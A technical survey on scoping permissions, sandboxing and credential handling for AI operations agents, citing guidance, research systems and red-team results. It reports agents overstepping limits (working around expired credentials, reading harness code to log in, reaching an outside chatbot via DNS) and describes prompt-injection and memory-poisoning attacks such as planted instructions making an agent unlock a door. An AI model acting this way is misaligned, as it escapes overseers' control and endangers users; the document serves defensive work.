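The joint guidance is a recommendation. It carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice, and the release notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urges organisations to "read and implement" it. Several items would make good tests. An auditor could check whether a credential still works after its job has ended, whether the agent can write to its own logs, and whether the system rejects an agent that is missing from the official register. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a task is "low-risk".

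The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on how companies could identify agents and control their access. NIST took comments until 2 April, including on ways to prevent prompt injection (NIST, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on next steps listed for 10 November. The project is supposed to produce a practical guide based on laboratory demonstrations with commercial products, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

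The proposals and questions NIST has published so far about agent identity contain no requirements for deployers. One idea, described in Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is logging that traces each action to the agent that took it and the person who delegated the permission. An auditor could easily test this by picking a change at random and asking the deployer to name both.

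MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, announced the framework on 22 January as guidance that recommends measures. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* also calls it a best-practice guide. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

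IMDA's testable recommendations include a unique identity for each agent, a central register of agents, and a rule that people cannot give an agent more rights than they have themselves. IMDA also suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. It concedes that current identity systems don't work well when one agent acts for several users with different rights, so a deployer might fail a test because suitable products don't exist yet. The deployer again decides whether the remaining risk is "tolerable".

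### Three tasks

The table applies the questions to reading logs, restarting a stateless service (one that keeps no data of its own between requests), and migrating a customer database to a new structure. The answers assume a medium-sized company with competent engineers but without Google's tooling.

| Question | Reading logs | Restarting a stateless service | Migrating a customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
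| Could a script do it? | Yes for known checks, no for an open search | Yes, if a clear condition calls for a restart | Yes, once someone has written the migration |
| What is the worst single action? | Exposing customer data or a secret | Stopping every copy at the busiest hour | Destroying or corrupting all customer records |
| Can anyone reverse it? | No, but a team can replace a leaked secret | Mostly, though failed requests may be lost | Only from a good backup, perhaps losing newer records |
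| Can anyone preview it? | Partly, by checking what a query covers | Yes, except for the load when copies reconnect | Partly, by rehearsing on a copy |
| Who answers for it? | The owner of the logged data | The owner of the service | The owner of the customer data |
| Decision | Grant, with filtered logs | Grant for one service, with approval at first | Refuse on the live database |

Letting an agent read logs can expose data even though it changes nothing, because the agent passes what it reads to a model and may repeat it elsewhere. Microsoft is still piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it. A deployer without such a filter could begin with logs that contain no customer data and give the agent no way to send data outside. A stranger's instruction in a log line could still mislead the engineer who reads the agent's findings, but it could not make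 a read-only agent restart anything.

The script is a serious option for the restart, since many platforms already restart a copy that fails a health check. The agent adds something only when a person would otherwise have to work out whether a restart is the right remedy. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026), a Google Cloud walk-through, describes an agent proposing a restart and an engineer approving it, and calls human approval important "at the moment". The incident is simulated, as the walk-through acknowledges, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how often the agent is right.

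The deployer can make permission to restart the service depend on safeguards. For example, it could grant the permission once the agent's credential covers only that service, the dry run lists the right copies, and the service has recovered within five minutes in a rehearsal. If the platform cannot restrict the credential that narrowly, the agent can still diagnose the fault and an engineer can do the restart.

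The migration fails on several questions. It could delete data, but a subtler error may be worse. Suppose it garbles the addresses of one customer in fifty and nobody notices for two weeks. Restoring the backup would erase two weeks of new orders, so engineers would have to repair the records individually. A dry run would list the planned changes but wouldn't reveal that the addresses come out wrong. Blocking the cloud platform's delete commands might not prevent data loss, because a migration can remove a column with a command sent directly to the database.

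The agent can write the migration without access to the live database and test it on a copy with invented customer data. An engineer can then review the result, check that the backup restores, and run the script. The engineer has to actually read the script first, because running it unread would give the agent nearly as much power as a production credential would.

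## Setting the agent's identity and permissions

After a deployer agrees that an agent may restart one service, someone has to turn that decision into permissions that software can check. Letting the agent work through an engineer's account, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro, is the quickest way to do this, but it fails for several reasons.

An engineer's account can usually do far more than any single task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's broad access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach.

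If an engineer and her agent share an account, the log records both under her name, so an investigator can't tell which of them restarted a service. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without locking her out. And when she moves to a more senior role, the agent gains her new permissions even if no one decided it should.

The alternative takes five steps:

1. Create an identity that only this agent uses, and name a person who owns it.
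2. List the operations the task needs and the resources each one applies to. "Restart" is too vague, while "restart the inventory service in staging" is something software can check.
3. Deny everything that is not on the list.
4. Set an expiry, so that the permissions end with the job, or after a fixed time if nobody closes the job.
5. Log every use, including refused calls, somewhere the agent cannot write.

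The second step can be more or less precise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes limits on which tools the agent can see, which steps it can use them in (based on need), what arguments it can pass to them, how much data they return, and what a sub-agent receives. For the log, Microsoft's engineers ask whether the platform can identify who requested each consequential action, what it touched, what data it carried, what evidence supported it and whose authority it used.

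### A restart agent before and after scoping

Suppose an agent's only job is to restart the inventory service in staging when it stops responding. Maya, an engineer, first runs it under her own account. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, her permissions might look like this:

```
permit (principal == User::"maya", action, resource);
```

The line lets Maya take any action on any resource, and the agent inherits all of it. After scoping, the agent has its own identity and two rules:

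```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"staging-restarter",
  action in [Action::"readLogs", Action::"readStatus"],
  resource == Service::"staging/inventory"
) when { context.now < context.runExpires };

permit (
  principal == Agent::"staging-restarter",
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource == Service::"staging/inventory"
) when { context.now < context.runExpires &&
         context.restartsThisRun == 0 };
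```

The first rule lets the agent read the service's logs and status until the run expires, say 30 minutes after it starts. The second lets it restart the service once. If one restart doesn't help, a second probably won't either, and repeated restarts keep the service down. The policy gate has to supply the time and the restart count from its own records, because an agent that reported its own count could reset it.

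| Call | With Maya's account | With the agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Read the staging inventory log | Yes | Yes |
| Restart the staging inventory service | Yes | Yes, once |
| Restart it again in the same run | Yes | No, the count is no longer zero |
| Restart the production inventory service | Yes | No, wrong resource |
| Install different software on the staging service | Yes | No, operation not listed |
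| Delete the staging database | Yes | No, neither operation nor resource listed |
| Restart the staging service the next morning | Yes | No, the run has expired |

The platform may not offer permissions this precise. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services across groups of machines, has no separate permission for restarting a service. Its usual restart command edits the service's configuration, so a credential that can restart the service can also make it run different software. The deployer can instead give the agent a tool that accepts only the service's name and makes the edit itself. This works only if the agent never holds the Kubernetes credential.

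### Whose authority a request carries

A team often shares one agent, so it acts for people with different rights. A deployer can handle this with the rule that a request carries only the authority that the caller, the agent and the task all allow:

*effective authority = caller's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means intersection. In the six agencies' firewall example, the update agent is allowed to delete logs but the insider who asks it to is not, so deletion is outside the intersection and the agent can't serve as a confused deputy. In the invoice example, the finance sub-agent is entitled to make payments and the user may well be too, but the payment fails because the task was to summarise an inbox, which requires only reading. If an administrator who is allowed to delete anything asks a restart agent for a deletion, the agent's own permissions block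 it.

Microsoft built Azure SRE Agent on a closely related rule that the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Before the model starts reasoning, the caller's role determines which tools and credentials the agent can use in that session, and which memory it can see or change. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour. Operators manage the shared settings, and only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate that authority.

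Shared memory needs protection because an agent's permissions are calculated from the overlap between its own rights and those of the current caller. Someone with few rights could teach a shared agent that a certain server is always safe to restart, and the agent could act on that a week later while working for an administrator. The restart would be allowed because every call would be within the administrator's rights. The deployer therefore has to require a separate permission for changing shared memory.

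The intersection rule also has to hold between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates an attack in which a user installs a web search agent from an outside source. Hidden instructions in the agent tell it to ask the household's smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, and it complies. Under the intersection rule, the lock agent would be limited to the authority it had received, which was to search the web, so it could not unlock the door.

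This only works if each request identifies the original caller and task, because the lock agent can't work out which permissions it shares with a caller it can't identify. One drawback is that a coordinating agent that isn't allowed to restart anything also can't ask a specialist agent for a restart, unless the deployer gives it a separate right to delegate restarts.

The rule cannot catch a permitted action with the wrong details. In another of Ji and colleagues' tests, a homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the house and says the ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to that message to substitute a different ID. Granting access is within the permissions of the owner, the agent and the task, so the agent gives the attacker access. The attack worked even against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. To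 stop it, a control would have to check where the ID came from.

When an alert starts the run, there is no caller whose permissions can limit the agent's. Azure SRE Agent, for example, can begin work after an incident, a failed deployment or a scheduled task, and it pauses when the next step needs a person's authority. A sensible substitute for the caller's permissions is a standing grant from the service's owner that lists what an agent may do in response to that type of alert. A powerful service account would be a poor substitute because its permissions would exclude almost nothing. The gate should also take the name of the affected service from the monitoring system's record, not from the text of the alert, because an outsider may have written part of that text.

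### Checking every call

Cedar only decides whether a request is allowed. The policy gate has to intercept each tool call, send Cedar the requester's identity, the action and the resource, and pass the call on only if Cedar allows it. Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, can make the same decisions using policies written in Rego.

When no rule covers a request, Cedar denies it, while Open Policy Agent returns no decision unless the policy sets a default. Deployers using Open Policy Agent therefore have to write the default refusal themselves. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action also overrides any rule that permits it. With either engine, the gate should refuse the call when the engine doesn't respond. Otherwise a failed check would let an action through, as in Azure SRE Agent's virtual machine shutdown.

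A gate that checks permissions only when the run starts misses later changes. The alert may clear, the engineer who started the run may lose her access, or the tools may change. Microsoft's engineers found that a server connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, could expand what it offered without notice after they had approved it. The protocol had no way to detect this.

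*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that even if a system checks every call, a permission may end after the check, while the call is under way. The system then has to process the end of the permission before the action takes effect, or check again immediately before it does. The extra checks needn't be slow, since policy checks in Ji and colleagues' system took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

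### Why the list is hard to write

The staging agent is easy to scope because it has one job. Most agents are more useful when they can take any task, but then nobody knows the right permissions until the task arrives. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with phone apps, whose developers know what an app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it.

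In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. In GitLab, the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. The system could clear the agent's prompt and work out new permissions from the second request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the system keeps the prompt, it has to work out the permissions while the prompt contains text from strangers.

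Investigating an outage is harder still, because the agent discovers what it needs along the way. For example, it may not know it has to read the database's status until it sees failed connections in the application's log.

Even when a task is known, there may be more than one smallest grant of permissions that is sufficient for it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and finds this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives always authorise different operations. Microsoft's scale of permission levels often doesn't help to choose between them. For example, a grant that reaches 355 endpoints, the addresses that programs call, has the same level as one that reaches 11.

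A deployer also can't give an agent a broad set of tools and trust it to use the least privileged one that works. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models do this more often after a temporary failure. This is consistent with the incidents in which agents worked around an expired credential or a missing tool.

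Deployers can ease the problem by granting read access more freely than write access, as long as the data is not sensitive. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle the rest.

### Programmable policies

*Progent* (2025) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. The rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions and specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. The deployer writes general rules, and a language model can add rules for each new request. After a tool returns a result, a model judges whether the rules need to change, so an agent can gain a permission it turns out to need partway through a task.

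*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in Progent. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks that corrupt the text an agent writes for its user. Its guarantees depend on handwritten rules that can be wrong, although it includes tools that look for errors and overlapping conditions. Hostile text in a tool's result could also lead the model that updates the rules to loosen them. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent as narrowing permissions automatically but expanding them only with approval, which would contain this last risk if the person approving the change notices the problem.

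*PRISM* (2026) presents a system that grants an agent only the tools its task needs. In testing, PRISM had a significantly smaller blast radius than Progent, its strongest competitor (p < 0.01). That result doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

Task success was lower with PRISM than with full access. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but that doesn't rule out a real loss. PRISM did worst on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools and the highest share of dangerous ones, where it completed 71.3% of tasks. It judged which tools were necessary with 84.3% accuracy there, so about one judgement in six was wrong. An agent with those permissions will sometimes lack a tool it needs or keep one it doesn't need.

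### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control enforces a central policy that individual users and programs cannot override. Ji and colleagues apply it to agents in a system called SEAgent. People and a language model first label each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between tools and agents, then checks the graph against its rules. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write if unfiltered outside text has already reached the agent. The rule is the same for every task, so nobody has to predict what each task will need.

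The team tested SEAgent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on either benchmark.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. On API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks, SEAgent made the correct tool calls more often than the undefended agent when a task needed one tool (75% against 70%) or at least three (68% against 63%), but less often when it needed two (71% against 79%). In a separate test with its memory component on, SEAgent scored only 50% on the two-tool tasks, against 74% for the undefended agent.

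These attack results may not carry over to operations. A public service's error log contains some unfiltered outside text. If a deployer labels the log that way, the rule above would stop an agent that has read it from restarting anything. Labelling the log as trusted would remove the protection. Ji and colleagues met the same problem when SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks that had used Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, even though anyone can edit it.

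SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, rather than denying it by default. The team demonstrated its defence against confused deputies with a case study, and did not enforce the policies when testing task completion with several agents. More importantly for operations, the design assumes that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out most of the documented harm.

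### Permissions that end with the subtask

Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO system manages permissions that an agent needs for only part of a task. Someone first writes a contract that lists the permissions the agent starts with, those it may request later, those it may never have, and the events that end each extra permission.

In one example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and a test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and the permitted kinds of access. Once the test passes, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and refuses any attempt to reuse it. The test result counts only because PORTICO launched the test itself, and the agent's own statement that it has finished has no effect.

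Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on small artificial code projects. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, the agent broke the contract in every run with full access, 86% of runs in a coarse sandbox, and 82% of runs with a fixed list of permitted tools. With PORTICO, it committed no violations in 85 runs.

On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access along the way, the agent completed 87% of runs under PORTICO, compared with 97% with full access. Under a stricter version that never granted extra access, it completed only 21%, which suggests that a narrow starting list is of little use unless the agent can ask for more.

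To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that granted the same permissions as PORTICO at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems finished the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, the comparison system always allowed it and PORTICO always refused. The same happened in six further cases where the model tried to change files, alter version-control data or send something over the network.

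The same contract set PORTICO's rules and defined what counted as a violation, so the zero violations show that PORTICO enforces its contract, but not that the contract was right. The reuse tests avoid this problem by using a separate answer file that PORTICO couldn't read.

Contracts can also end a permission too early. In additional runs on real code projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while a version that did not withdraw permissions completed all 42. Nobody has measured how long contracts take to write. For an operations team, an obvious time to end a permission would be when an alert clears, but Santos-Grueiro did not test databases or hosted services.

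### Permissions with a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should hold a small baseline of permissions and borrow more from a budget, within limits its owner has set. A borrowed permission returns automatically when its lease expires or the budget runs out, and the agent can return it sooner. Sub-agents draw on their parent's budget, so an agent gains nothing by creating copies of itself. The cost per minute is

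*cost rate = s × Σ(h × w)*

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The power *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out or change something. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination the session already has. One of the three elements gives 1.5 and two give 3. The system refuses the third outright, whatever the budget.

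Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, and now has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public project adds a way to send data out. An agent that reads for six minutes and then also writes for six uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. If it borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240.

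Unusually, the proposal shows the agent these prices so that it can choose a cheaper plan. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would do so. Their figures come from an illustrative simulation, not an experiment, so they report no rates of attack success or task completion. In the simulation, an agent under attack borrows read access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but it can't publish them because that would require the forbidden combination.

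The budget limits how much permission an agent can hold and for how long, but a leak can take seconds. An attacker could also drain the budget and leave an operations agent unable to repair a real outage. The system can only limit permissions it tracks, so a forgotten key like the one at PocketOS would bypass it.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Permissions that are sensible for each agent alone can be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes evidence to a review queue and a second agent that reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Reviewing each agent separately might reveal nothing wrong, even though the first agent can influence the decision about its own access.

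Parisel's method looks for such cases before deployment. It arranges a company's resources in a tree and measures the distance between two of them as

*d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch they share and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Finance and engineering share a branch at depth 1, so two highly sensitive resources, one from each, are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can communicate directly, and if their permissions lie far enough apart.

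A design passes if it meets three conditions. No agent's reach, counting the reach of the agents it can influence, may exceed a set distance. The deployer must have approved every arrow. And no agent may influence another in a way that undermines an approval or joins areas that should stay separate. In the review example, both agents are well within the distance limit of 0.5, but the design fails the third condition.

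The method produces warnings but doesn't block anything while agents run. Parisel gives a worked example but no test, so there is no evidence of how many real problems it finds or false alarms it raises. It also doesn't distinguish reading a resource from deleting it, and it ignores the order of events. Its labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which an agent that restarts services is most likely to harm.

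### Choosing for an operations agent

The published results can't be used to rank these approaches, because the teams used different tasks and measured different outcomes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria. It recommends measuring attacks prevented, along with wrongly refused calls, the burden on users, delay and the quality of audit records.

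A deployer whose agent has one narrow job needs only the staging policy and a gate, not the research systems. Engineers can read the whole policy in a minute. For an agent that investigates open-ended incidents, the most relevant evidence is for permissions that end with the subtask, because Santos-Grueiro also tested what happens after a legitimate need ends. A deployer can copy the basic idea with ordinary tools by letting the agent read within agreed limits, issuing each write permission for a named service, and withdrawing it when the alert clears.

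## Isolating the agent and keeping credentials from it

Policy gates that refuse restarts and permissions that end when an alert clears don't help if the agent can rewrite the gate or copy the key. In the first version of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's engineers kept the harness, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials on one machine. They had taken this layout from coding assistants, which usually run with an engineer watching, whereas operations agents often run unattended.

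### Why the harness needs its own machine

Code that shares a file system with the harness can read the harness's files and may be able to change them. Microsoft's agent learned how to log itself in by reading the harness's source code. It could have read a check inside the harness too, and might have been able to change it. Code on the same machine can also use the harness's network connection and often the keys in its settings.

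Separate folders don't help much if everything runs under one identity. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox managed by a control program on the machine that runs it. The control program accepts commands from any process under its own user account. If software that coordinates agents can open a shell under that account, it can approve its own network connections, so Ghosh tells operators to run that software under a different account. Cloud machines have a similar weakness, because a program on one can often get the machine's own credentials from the metadata service, which has a fixed internal address. Ghosh's sandbox blocks connections to that address even if it is on the list of permitted destinations.

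Microsoft has since split its system so that the harness runs in a trusted environment and the code the model writes runs in a small virtual machine. The agent can install packages and start programs freely in the virtual machine, but it cannot reach the software that sets its permissions.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same change to a service that hosts agents for customers. Under the old design, an attacker could get tokens just by planting an instruction that made the model read its own environment, and could then use those tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued narrower tokens, but that relies on guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve.

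*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tests attacks on four open-source agents that people run on their own machines. A good sandbox should stop five of the attacks, such as collecting stored credentials or changing the agent's configuration. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and none worked on Nanobot with its sandbox switched on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of small gaps.

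Even with sandboxing, one user of a shared agent could extract another's data on all four systems. A team that shares an operations agent therefore also needs a separate session and workspace for each user.

### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies them this way and adds another group for sandboxes built into a programming language's runtime.

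| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What it costs | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files and network access the rules leave open | Very little, with a start in milliseconds | The files and destinations the rules cover, unless the kernel has a flaw |
| Container | The kernel, but not the host's view of files and processes | Preparing an image, and some delay on very short tasks | The host's other files and processes, unless the kernel has a flaw |
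| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but only through a second kernel that intercepts requests | Slower file access and connections, and trouble with some tools | The same, with fewer kernel flaws in reach |
| MicroVM | The hardware | A start of up to a second, and memory that stays occupied | The host, even if the code takes over the sandbox's own kernel |

A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Microsoft chose microVMs because containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel bug can expose every container on the machine. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds, according to Ghosh. Microsoft's *sandboxes overview* gives a start time of under a second, because the service keeps machines ready in advance.

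MicroVMs still share a processor. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which data leaked between Firecracker microVMs through side effects in the hardware. Such leaks matter most when strangers' programs run on the same machine.

*Sandlock* (2026) describes containers and microVMs as too heavy for a single 50-millisecond call, and aims to start a restricted process in under 10 milliseconds. An operations agent rarely needs that speed, because it spends much longer waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design used for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. In that design, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. gVisor also makes sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower, but this hardly affects the agents' response times.

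A container may be enough for an agent that runs no code of its own, such as one that can only pass a service name to a restart tool. A microVM is safer for an agent that writes and runs programs. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

### One code push

Tools in an isolated sandbox still have to log in to other systems. For example, an agent that has traced an outage to a wrong setting may need to push a corrected file to the company's GitHub repository. Microsoft's approach lets the sandbox use credentials without holding them.

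1. The agent runs the normal push command in its microVM. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives an opaque handle, a string that is worthless anywhere else.
2. Git puts the handle in its request. The request can leave only through the egress proxy, a program outside the microVM that handles all its outgoing traffic.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the push now running, that the request goes to the approved repository, that it performs only the approved operation, such as pushing one branch, and that the handle is unused.
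4. If all four checks pass, the proxy puts a short-lived real credential into the request and sends it to GitHub.
5. The handle stops working when the request completes.

The real credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the model's prompt, or the logs. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to push to a different repository, the proxy blocks the push. The agent also has no reason to repair an expired login, because the proxy's side of the system renews it.

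Other designs separate the key from the agent but check less. Ghosh's proxy ties each placeholder to exact host names and one field of the request. A placeholder for GitHub therefore works for anything the underlying token permits there, and it keeps working throughout the session. Maiti puts the keys in a second container beside the agent. That container adds the keys to outgoing requests and limits the requests' rate, size and destination. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a sandbox from the cloud company Vercel that adds credentials at its firewall.

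Microsoft has not published a test of its proxy. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar product, made by their own company, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Code in the sandbox got an authenticated reply from GitHub but found no key in its environment or in the usual file locations. No key appeared in the replies from three outside services that return whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the team did not test redirected requests or a compromised destination.

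The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it can use every key. Ghosh tested his software with malformed input and found nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log showed only the approved one. No study has yet tested whether a capable agent can escape his sandbox when told to.

### Which destinations the sandbox can reach

Under default-deny egress, the proxy refuses every outgoing connection unless a rule allows it. This would have stopped Microsoft's agent from sending a screenshot to an unknown text-recognition service. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes rules that can specify the host, path and type of request, and a log where deployers can review what the proxy allowed and refused.

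A default denial is enforced only under full traffic inspection. Partial inspection doesn't support deny rules, and with inspection off, traffic bypasses the policy. An engineer who lowers the inspection level to get a broken tool working can therefore remove the block without editing the rules.

An allowlist does little to prevent misuse of a stolen credential, because the agent often needs to reach the same hosts where a thief would use it. If the sandbox contains a real GitHub token and GitHub is on the list, hostile code can use the token on other repositories, or publish it on a GitHub page for someone outside to collect, while connecting only to an approved host. With Microsoft's handles, the sandbox contains no token to publish, and the handle doesn't work for another repository.

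Other data can still leave through an approved host. For example, Ghosh describes a package server that fetches files from any address a caller names, and so can forward data to a destination the proxy would have refused. He sees no fix except shortening the list of approved hosts. Data can also leave in messages. NemoClaw was the only agent in Pirch and colleagues' tests that blocked requests to arbitrary websites, but the team could still make it send messages to strangers.

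An agent can also send data out through DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numeric address before connecting to it. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. Ghosh's microVM has no network card, and the host does all lookups. The host looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved the connection. Microsoft's full inspection blocks most non-web traffic but allows Azure's DNS.

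Someone has to maintain the list of allowed destinations. Maiti notes that large services change their IP addresses, which breaks rules based on them, and that agents sometimes need temporary access to a new destination. Ghosh's proxy holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes so that a person can approve it. That may work during the day, but overnight the connection will probably fail because nobody is there to approve it.

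### Secrets in tool output

A tool can return a secret unrelated to the agent's own login. A log may contain a customer's password, and a legitimate cloud command may return a database connection string. Once the secret is in the prompt, it can spread, as the customer's credential did at Microsoft.

A filter has to remove secrets before the text reaches the model, because training the model to keep them isn't enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary replies carry some information about a secret in its prompt even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. An attacking model trained for the paper recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

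In tests reported in *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), agents completed only 2.5% of tasks when a generic filter blanked out sensitive text. The paper's own filter replaces each secret with an invented value in the same format and keeps the structure of file paths. Trusted software restores the real values when a tool needs them. With this filter, agents did nearly as well as with unfiltered text, and none of 852 planted credentials leaked. The rewriting took about 14 microseconds per turn, not counting an optional detector that looks at meaning.

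Filters like these work only on secrets they recognise, and planted test values may be easier to recognise than real ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, withdrew a perfect score for its filter because the scenarios behind the score turned out to contain no secrets. The one scenario that did contain a secret used a format the filter could not detect. Full tests covered only 3 of the 14 key formats the filter was supposed to handle.

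Filtering is more reliable when the software knows a credential's exact value. Ghosh's proxy searches replies for the keys its operator has registered and for several encoded forms of them. His sandbox leaves out files that usually hold credentials and won't start if a registered key appears in the agent's working files. These measures don't catch a password that a customer typed into a support ticket, so limiting which tickets and logs the agent can read is still worthwhile.

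### What NVIDIA's red team found

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of such tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. The agents the team could exploit usually had the same failures:

- They answered people who had no business using them. Several held one user's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. This was the most common failure.
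- Their tools could run any code, either through a general command line or by writing files that another program later ran.
- Nothing limited their outgoing connections.
- They had secrets in plain text within reach, in settings, files and command histories.

Maiti found the last problem in his own company's agents. One agent had 12 keys, including a GitHub token, in a file that its command line loads at start-up.

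Access control worked well, and agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Tight egress limits forced the testers to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. However, those limits did not protect secrets already in the sandbox, because the testers could persuade agents to reveal them in the chat. Instructions to behave safely routinely failed, and so did using a second model to judge the first one's actions.

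NVIDIA recommends access control first, followed by a hardened sandbox, blocking outbound network traffic by default, and keeping secrets out of the environment. It also advises letting agents install software only from vetted sources. The order reflects the testers' experience, but they don't report how many agents they tested or how often each control worked. One of the sandboxes they suggest, OpenShell, is NVIDIA's own.

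### What isolation costs

Splitting the harness from the sandbox can save time because the model can start before a container is set up, and some sessions never need one. By Anthropic's own measurements, the median wait for an agent's first output fell by about 60% compared with its earlier design, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

Idle sandboxes use up memory. *TideSand* (2026) measured agent tasks and found that they use the processor in bursts but keep their memory in between. Microsoft's service can suspend an idle sandbox, save its memory and restore it in under a second.

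Ghosh's first release took considerable engineering work, with about 25,600 lines of code excluding tests. He has not measured how much it slows an agent down. It doesn't support SSH, the usual way of logging in to a server, which rules out some operations work. Inspecting all traffic also breaks programs that accept only one particular security certificate, because the proxy has to present its own.

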